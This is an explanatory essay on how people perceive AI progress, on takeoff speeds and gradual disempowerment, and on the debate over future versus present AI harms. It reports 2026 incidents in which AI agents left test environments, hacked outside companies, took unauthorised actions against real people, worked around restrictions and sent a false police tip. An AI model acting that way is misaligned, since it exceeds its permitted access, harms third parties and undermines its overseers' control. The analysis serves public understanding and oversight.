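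Distrust may play a part too. Only 15 per cent of Americans in Anthropic's 2025 survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. A sceptical person can try a chatbot and accept what it does today, but give little weight to a company's predictions or its reports on models nobody else can use, which is reasonable when they can't check those claims. But the survey question was about making decisions, and someone who distrusts a company's judgement may still believe its test results.

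Part of the gap is probably real disagreement about the future. Specialists such as Erdil and Patel disagree about it too. People who expect AI to change the world are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, so its employees were probably unusual even before they joined. Their 91 per cent is therefore a poor standard for judging how mistaken the public is.

The disagreement seems to be more about AI than about economics. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the public and the staff have similar ideas about how the labour market works but different experiences of AI.

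Experts and the public also disagree about whether AI will be good for people, and this gap is easy to confuse with the one over how much AI has improved. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew finding that 73 per cent of AI experts, but only 23 per cent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. A person can dislike the prospect of AI because they expect it to become extremely capable. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of Pew discussed this "night and day" gap and attributed the public's unease partly to a fear that people can't control AI.

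Expectations can also change quickly. When Morning Consult repeated its questions with 7,613 US adults between 17 and 24 September 2026, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 per cent in August to 44 per cent, the largest change on any question. Earlier in September, OpenAI had announced that its agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The survey can't show that this caused the rise, but the timing is consistent with the argument that people notice a striking event much more easily than another release with better test scores. The news also made the public's August answer look too cautious, although a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry or medicine would usually need laboratory work that a mathematical proof does not.

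## Does gradual progress make AI risks easier or harder to act on?

Gradual progress gives people more time to respond to the risks of AI, but few obvious moments to do so. Writers on AI safety have disagreed for years about which effect matters more.

### The case that it helps

OpenAI releases its models in steps partly because it thinks each one prepares people for the next. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all intellectual work at least as well as people. A gradual transition would give the public and governments time to see what is happening and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

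OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this policy "iterative deployment" and contrasts two views of how AGI might arrive. In the first, AGI arrives in a sudden leap, so today's systems teach little about it and the safest course is to treat each one as more dangerous than it looks. OpenAI says it took that approach in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

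Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, which looks much like iterative deployment. Brundage's stronger criticism was that the new account leaned towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. People learn from using a model, which is a good reason to start small and watch closely, but this doesn't settle how much doubt should stop a release.

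A more cautious form of the policy has had some success. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of one model exposed faults that the company's tests had missed, and staff paused access while they improved the safeguards.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI would develop through many intermediate steps because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly worse AGI first. By the time the full version arrived, the worse one would already have transformed economies and armies, and nobody could still mistake AI for a minor technology. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he defined this "slow takeoff" as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

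Even "slow" progress can be fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent for the world economy recently. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is far too steep to ski down. The post describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. Continuous progress can therefore still be too fast for institutions to use the extra time it is supposed to give them.

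### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people can see evidence of a danger and still not act on it. The essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke flowed into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. Only three of the eight groups of three students reported it, even though it grew thick enough to make them cough. If students in groups had acted independently and been as likely to report the smoke as those who were alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 per cent of the groups. Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10 per cent reported it.

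Yudkowsky attributes this to the fear of looking foolish. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, because alarms often ring when nothing is burning. But people hesitate when they see smoke and leave calmly when an alarm rings. Once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody risks embarrassment by leaving.

In Yudkowsky's view, AGI has no such alarm because nobody has agreed on a result that would make it respectable to react. Experts may not provide one either, since they can be wrong about their own field until shortly before a breakthrough. The essay cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later led the project that produced the first one.

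OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalls that people had talked about the Turing test for decades, yet daily life "just kept going" when AI passed it. The test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, might have served as a signal. Such a signal is even less likely if, as OpenAI believes, the first AGI is one point in a long series of systems, because no particular release will stand out as the moment it arrived.

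The smoke experiment is a limited guide to what governments will do. It lasted minutes and involved strangers with no duties to one another, whereas governments employ people to look for danger and have years to hear from them. But officials can also fear looking foolish, especially if they call for expensive rules against a harm that has not happened yet.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that might happen without any alarming event. Their premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product, but also without trying, because a business can't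 survive without workers and customers.

The process that Kulveit and colleagues fear begins when companies replace staff with AI because it is cheaper and faster. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. Less money then goes to workers, who have less to spend as consumers and less power to strike. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so they have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be more independent of the population. AI also takes over work in the police and the army, where people might have refused an order. It produces more and more of what people read and watch, until ideas can spread and survive without benefiting the people who hold them.

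Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to correct a failing one, as when a government regulates a market, can simply move the problem. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to change the law and public opinion.

In the milder version of the scenario, people stay prosperous but lose their say over where society is going. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable. The early signs could be pleasant in both. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI automates part of the work, then collapse before AI can do all of it, so anyone who judged the danger by wages would be reassured at first.

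Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society in this scenario slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, but people who feel threatened by a technology usually organise against it. They may do so long before the threat is real, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks some of the greatest disruption could come from conflict over AI that people expect but that does not yet exist.

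The objection is convincing against any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, but they list reasons why resistance might fail and say little about how it might succeed. Some opposition already exists, such as public hostility to data centres, which Amodei regards as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. But resistance may come too late. Workers have the most bargaining power while employers still need them, and if wages rise first, many may see no reason to use that power until it is gone.

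### Getting used to small departures

People whose job is to watch for danger can get used to it too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on its last flight. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found such damage. The shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and carried on. More damage followed, and each safe return made the next launch easier to justify. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the people responsible had largely followed the rules, but that what they counted as acceptable had gradually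 changed.

The same thing could happen with AI releases. Suppose a company approves any model that seems no more than 10 per cent riskier than the last one. After 20 releases, the accepted risk could be almost seven times what it was at the start, though no single decision would have looked reckless. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts slow improvement with setting off the first atomic bomb or starting a particle collider. Those projects had a clear line to cross, so there was an obvious time to check for catastrophe. Researchers who improve a system slowly may take every step without checking carefully.

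The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a real case of drift in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models. It admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

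One difference from Vaughan's case is that NASA's engineers accepted more and more damage to much the same rocket, while AISI kept the same practice as the models changed. When AI improves steadily, a safety team can fall behind without lowering its standards.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap in filtering lasted eleven months, until April 2026. Vaughan's idea of normalisation would apply if staff knew about the gap and came to accept it. If nobody had noticed, it was an oversight, which calls for better checking rather than a stricter attitude to known risks.

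### Did attention follow the trend or the events in 2026?

The year 2026 offers a partial test, because capability announcements, incidents and calls for regulation came within months of each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the growing pressure for government action to three disclosures AI companies made between April and July, listed in the table. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the proposals in Congress.

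| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit old, undetected flaws in widely used software | Capability |
| 4 June | Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80 per cent of its code, and called for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide | Capability and response |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and hacked outside companies | Incident |
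| 28 July | AISI discovered the unauthorised actions in its test | Incident, not yet public |
| 28 July | AI company employees published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | Response |
| 7 August | OpenAI said its coming model Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities | Capability |
| September | Amodei called for slower progress, and OpenAI endorsed four more California bills | Response |
| 9 October | Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites | Incident |
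| November | Amodei proposed principles for legislation | Response |
| By 4 December | Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of them yet law | Response |

More than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed the July letter (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter still worked somewhat like a fire alarm, because privately worried employees at AI companies could now see that many colleagues were worried too.

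Several of the people involved said they were responding to the trend. Sam Altman said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that the case for caution rested on rapid progress and increasingly superhuman abilities, and that people shouldn't read too much into one incident. Amodei's first reason for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that "the recent jump in capabilities" had led the company to support some California bills it had not endorsed before.

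But Altman also told reporters that the July hacking was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios, and it led OpenAI to pause training. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, noted renewed attention to the risks of advanced AI the day after OpenAI disclosed the hacking. In June, Amodei had written that safety advocates could see for years where the trend was heading but could hardly persuade policymakers. He thought recent evidence, above all Mythos, had made both the power and the risks of AI "undeniable". Lockwood quotes a January essay by Amodei that contrasts swings in public sentiment with "a smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do.

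The best explanation is probably that people inside the companies responded to both, because they see the measurements, while most people outside needed something specific to respond to, though not necessarily an accident. Mythos had caused no disaster when Anthropic announced it, but "this model can break into software you use" is easier to act on than a rising curve. Some responses began before any of the events in the table. According to Amodei, Anthropic helped to pass laws in California and New York that require AI companies to be open about their safety procedures. Companies and legislators were already working on these in 2025.

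The order of events also doesn't show what caused what. More capable models can produce both more incidents and more calls for regulation, so the two would rise together even if no incident had changed anyone's mind. Some of the responses were probably already under way. The letter came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but OpenAI had helped with the wording, and collecting 1,200 signatures takes time. The letter can't have been a response to the AISI incident, which AISI discovered on the day the letter was published. Amodei had proposed in June, before the July incidents, that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

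Companies also choose when to make announcements and have an interest in the result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. By contrast, lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked the leading laboratories to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

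### What turns a trend into a decision

A trend doesn't show when to act, so someone has to choose the point beforehand. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

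In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Astra had played no part in the July hacking, so test results led to this costly decision before the model had done any known harm. OpenAI also acted without proof that Astra had reached the Critical level, which partly answers Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof.

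However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the threshold as reasons for a wider slowdown, which included a two-week pause in one kind of training, so this case doesn't show the effect of a threshold alone. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the advice of the group that oversees the framework, and the company can revise the framework. By 3 September, Axios expected Astra's release any day. A threshold set by law would be harder for a company to change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include outside testing and let the government block risky training.

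Thresholds depend on accurate measurements, which is a reason for outsiders to make them regularly and in public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of this kind, covering AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a separate *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk was very low. Repeated assessments also let readers see when a rating changes. In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from models acting against human intentions "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web.

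Measurements may be the only warning of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Choosing a threshold would be much harder than for hacking, because people can reasonably disagree about how much of the economy AI should run.

Incident reports can reveal faults that nobody had thought to measure, if they arrive soon enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, reported that Claude had mostly worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one July case, Claude sent a false tip to a police website, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false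 tip* (2026). Lehane says OpenAI supports a legal duty to notify organisations promptly when a model gets past their security and reaches protected systems or data. Such a duty would also give companies less control over when bad news comes out.

Lawmakers have to allow for progress that happens before their rules take effect. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer. If METR's time horizon kept doubling about every 110 days, it would grow about 30-fold in that time. A rule written for the models of December 2026 could be out of date by the time it took effect, but a rule tied to a measured capability would apply to any model that had reached it.

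## Why do critics say that talk of future AI diverts attention from present harms?

Critics say that the public, the press and governments can deal with only so many problems at once, so attention to machines that might one day escape human control leaves less for people whom AI already harms. Many add that such talk suits AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and a company looks less responsible for a machine that seems to act by itself.

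### How the argument developed

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Four of the paper's authors objected three days later.

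Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the "AI pause" letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic text and images were spreading prejudice and misleading people, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is one of the most important moral aims. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering AI output.

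Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had two co-authors, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, who then worked at the AI company Hugging Face, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

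In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also warned publicly of AI's dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Two weeks later more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

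In June, Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the same image lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

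Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They wrote that "boosters", who promise a paradise, and "doomers", who predict extinction, share an almost religious faith in the technology. Scroll.in's reviewer added that AI hype is "meant to distract us" from unfair work, stereotypes and environmental damage. This charge is stronger than the one from 2023 because it alleges intent. Eye's reviewer summarised the book more mildly, as saying that doomers exaggerate the industry's importance and ignore its present dangers.

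In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (MIT Technology Review, September 2026), Gebru and Bender accuse the press of repeating humanizing language that AI companies chose to make their software look like the beginnings of AGI. The introduction to bianet's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), says that words such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models" shift responsibility and also advertise a company's product as superhuman. The 2023 statement had already made the point about responsibility, saying that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

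### Five mechanisms

These writers describe several ways that talk about future AI might do damage. Each could occur without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

| Mechanism | What would happen if the critics are right |
|---|---|
| Limited public concern | People who hear more about extinction worry less about fraud or discrimination |
| Limited news space | Stories about future AI replace stories about present harms |
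| Limited money and policy time | Grants, staff and lawmakers' time move away from present harms |
| Free publicity | Warnings of danger bring AI companies investment, customers or influence |
| Shifted blame | People hold a company less responsible when they read that its model "went rogue" |

Publicity and shifted blame could do harm even if people had unlimited attention, so an experiment on how much people worry can't refute all of the critics' claims.

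### Limited public concern

The simplest version of the claim is that people have a fixed amount of concern, so someone who worries about superintelligence would have less left for a neighbour wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies that a new reason to fear something rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller, and often makes them seem larger. A tenant who learns that the landlord ignored a fire inspection will probably worry more about the wiring too. Mowshowitz accepts that focus is sometimes limited, especially in politics. Opponents may also pick out the weakest of several arguments and ignore the rest.

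The reply is plausible when both worries are about the same thing, such as a company that people don't trust. But extreme scenarios might also make ordinary harms look trivial by comparison. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, people judged each case against others they had recently seen, so a biased hiring program might seem minor to someone who has just read about human extinction. Survey experiments can measure which effect is larger.

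### Limited news space

Critics blame journalists as well as the people journalists quote. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by academic ethicists who think doomsayers, and the reporters who invite them, distract the public from present risks. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complains about the attention given to a 27-year-old who left Anthropic after four months, warning of an existential risk. Bode thinks such coverage overshadows the deadlier problem that America's public-interest regulators no longer function.

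News coverage matters here because the amount of coverage an issue receives affects how important people think it is, a finding known as agenda-setting. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in a study of the 1968 US presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, and compared the answers with the news those voters could see. The correlation between the two was 0.97 for the major issues. This didn't prove that coverage had influenced voters, since editors may have been choosing stories their readers already cared about. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues later tested whether coverage was the cause by showing people edited television newscasts for a week. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in US defence came to rate defence as a more important problem.

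Agenda-setting gives good reason to expect that coverage of extinction makes extinction seem more important, but it doesn't follow that discrimination will seem less important, which the critics' case also requires. Jian-Hua Zhu argued in 1992 that issues compete in this way because news space and public attention are limited. However, the result can depend on the survey question. One issue can gain only if another loses when pollsters ask for the single most important problem facing the country, but all the ratings can rise if they ask people to rate each problem separately.

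If readers treat everything about AI as one issue, a story about extinction could make them more interested in chatbots that give bad medical advice. Editors might respond by hiring a second AI reporter and cutting sports coverage. The space for AI stories plainly grows when AI is in the news, whereas the critics' mechanism requires it to stay roughly fixed. On a particular day, though, a front page has room for only a few stories, and one about a resignation over extinction risk can easily displace a report on benefit payments.

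### Limited money and policy time

Critics assume that resources spent on one problem are unavailable for another. This is clearly true of money and officials' time, which are easier to count than worry. A civil servant can't spend the same afternoon on two problems. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a 2023 essay on the fast.ai website, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the ongoing pandemic or the nuclear danger raised by the war in Ukraine.

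Critics say that talk of future AI diverts attention from present harms even when it comes from politicians unfriendly to the industry. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) objected to Senator Bernie Sanders hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. In a 2023 Scientific American article, they had also complained that regulators were being misdirected, and accused corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to turn attention to imaginary scenarios.

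Critics also say that the AI industry writes its own rules while public discussion focuses on doomsday. In the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called this "regulatory capture", meaning that regulation ends up serving the companies it should control. Gebru thinks AI companies want to police themselves so that courts won't hold them liable under existing laws. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that President Trump and leading AI executives had signed voluntary safety standards two days before the interview. Stoller (2026) makes a similar argument to Gebru's in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*.

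One reply is that the same rules can address both present harms and future risks. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In March 2023, the pause letter and its critics both called for ways to identify synthetic media. Gebru and colleagues also wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, which would help an auditor looking for racial bias and probably one looking for dangerous abilities. But the overlap is only partial. A law that covers only the largest models would miss a cheap program that screens job applicants, and better pay for content moderators would not stop a model from hacking.

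Rules on present harms and rules on future risks don't have to compete for resources, even when they are separate. Suppose a regulator has 40 inspectors who examine hiring and benefits software. A new law that moves 15 of them to tests for catastrophic risk takes effort away from present harms, but a law that funds 15 new inspectors for those tests does not. The critics would need to show that work on future risks draws on existing staff and money rather than new funding.

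Spending less time on existential risk does not guarantee more time for present harms, because the time saved may go to promoting the industry. Brookings welcomed the move away from existential risk at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, arguing that resources were limited and other AI risks were more urgent. But the US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity".

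Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once agreed that talk of future AI diverts attention from present harms, but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He considered public opinion and the groups that lobby governments separately, and thought that attention had not been diverted in either case. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

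### Free publicity for companies

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term from the start. The scientists who coined it were writing a funding proposal and needed a label that would group several unrelated projects and distinguish them from the rival field of cybernetics. Today the same label covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess and translate, which makes them look like one technology that can learn anything. The label also gets some of its appeal from science fiction. Bender said in a National Geographic article, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

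These critics argue that warnings of extinction also serve as advertising, because a machine that could overthrow governments sounds like a better investment than one that makes payroll mistakes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry's growth. Gebru told Democracy Now! that executives call their systems "superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems".

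But a company can hurt its own business by advertising that its product is dangerous. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, agrees that awe brings funding, but also credits the latest alarm with getting lawmakers to take regulation seriously, citing a stalled bipartisan bill and new action by states and cities. After announcing that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, OpenAI slowed its development. A company that wanted only publicity would probably avoid frightening the people who can restrict its product. But it might accept that risk if it expected to shape the restrictions or thought they would hurt its competitors more.

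The publicity explanation also conflicts with the history. Ball says in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the extinction story. But Yudkowsky was writing about the danger years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so although companies may have exploited the story, they didn't invent it.

The fast.ai essay suggested a test of sincerity, under which industry leaders who believed that their current or next systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres immediately. A leader could answer that competitors would carry on. That belief suits someone who wants to keep building, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Even a sincere warning can sell a product, so records of investment and lobbying would be better evidence than guesses about motives.

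### Blame moved from firms to machines

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face gave critics their clearest example. Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* quotes headlines from the New York Times, Wired and the Washington Post in which OpenAI's models "went rogue" or "escaped containment". Those phrases leave out OpenAI's decisions to remove the model's cybersecurity blocks and to run the test on a machine with a live network connection. A commentary from the University of Sydney calls the hack "a gross failure of security governance" and says that the phrase "going rogue" blames the technology.

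The critics are right that a sentence like "The model escaped" leaves out whom to hold responsible. "OpenAI connected a model to the internet after removing its safeguards" can also be accurate, and it includes that information. The headlines all named OpenAI, though, so readers could easily learn whose model it was.

Calling a product unpredictable may also increase its maker's responsibility. In English law, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if they were careful, because everyone knows that tigers are dangerous. A company that has warned for years that its models might act against instructions cannot easily claim to be surprised when one does. Researchers could test whether ordinary readers think this way by giving two groups differently worded accounts of the same incident and asking how much compensation the company should pay.

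### The reverse charge

Some people who worry about extinction make the opposite complaint. Yudkowsky, for example, has said that concern about smaller, current problems derailed efforts to prevent AI from killing everyone. If people think bias is the main problem, a company can reduce the bias and keep building more powerful systems.

Mowshowitz thinks the Trump administration and many people in Congress came to dislike the word "safety" because they associated it with AI ethics, so they stopped listening to warnings about extinction as well. The US government did remove "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute in 2025, but we can't tell from the new name why officials chose it. Mowshowitz's explanation somewhat conflicts with his own view that worries reinforce each other, unless the public and politicians react differently.

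Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, criticised the journal Nature for ignoring the consequences of being wrong. If the journal overestimates the danger of extinction, the world wastes some money and time. If it underestimates the danger, nobody may be left to correct the mistake. Critics can reply that this reasoning gives great weight to any disaster someone can imagine, however unlikely, while the people harmed now are certain to exist. Brookings would give most effort to urgent risks but insists that policymakers also understand the existential one. The claim that talk of present harms diverts attention from future risks needs evidence just as much as the original claim does, and an experiment that finds no diversion in one direction doesn't rule it out in the other.

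### What still counts as speculative in 2026?

An AI system breaking into another company's computers without being told to would once have been a standard example of a speculative danger, but by the end of July 2026 it had happened. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argued that the recent reports were reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

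The critics answer that the events were real but the descriptions of them were misleading. Gebru and Bender say that experts who looked into the hacking found that poor security was central to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that the hack reached four accounts and that researchers called it noisy, old-fashioned and possible to stop. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, accepts that AI's problems are multiplying but denies that any involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

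MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (roughly "Old enemies draw close: what is odd about AI giants all calling for a slowdown") suggests that the hack came from a defective model whose training had failed, rather than one that was too clever. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because many safety researchers worry that training will fail to produce the behaviour developers want, and such a defect becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable. Gebru and Bender's doubts about AI's mathematical achievements also now look weaker, since OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis about a month after their article appeared.

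Part of the disagreement comes from using "speculative" in two senses. A danger can be speculative because nothing like it has happened yet, or because it would be far worse than anything that has. Unauthorised hacking by AI agents has already happened, so it belongs with present harms, while human extinction is still speculative in both senses. Such hacking is some evidence that developers can lose control of a system, but it doesn't show that a loss of control would be permanent or that people couldn't stop it.

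Newport, a computer scientist who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, thinks belief in it can directly cause harm in the present. In his view, people convinced that humanity's fate depends on their winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way, and he sees OpenAI's "reckless" experiments as an example. If he is right, a journalist investigating the hack would have to ask what OpenAI's staff believed about the future.

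## Does the evidence show that one worry displaces the other?

The evidence so far mostly doesn't show that one worry displaces the other. In the largest experiments on the question, people who read warnings about extinction didn't consistently become less concerned about the harms AI does now. But those experiments test only one of the five ways critics say talk of future AI could do damage.

| Mechanism | Verdict | Reason |
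|---|---|---|
| Limited public concern | Tested and unsupported | Warnings of extinction did not reliably lower concern about present harms |
| Limited news space | Untested | Extinction gets a small share of AI news, but no study has checked whether it pushes out other stories |
| Limited money and policy time | Untested | Grants and laws from 2023 show no obvious loss, but nobody knows what would have happened otherwise |
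| Free publicity | Untested | Warnings and investment rose together, which doesn't show that one caused the other |
| Shifted blame | Untested | The evidence is about how people write, not whom readers blame |

### Experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

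Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would not vary between groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings.

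| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
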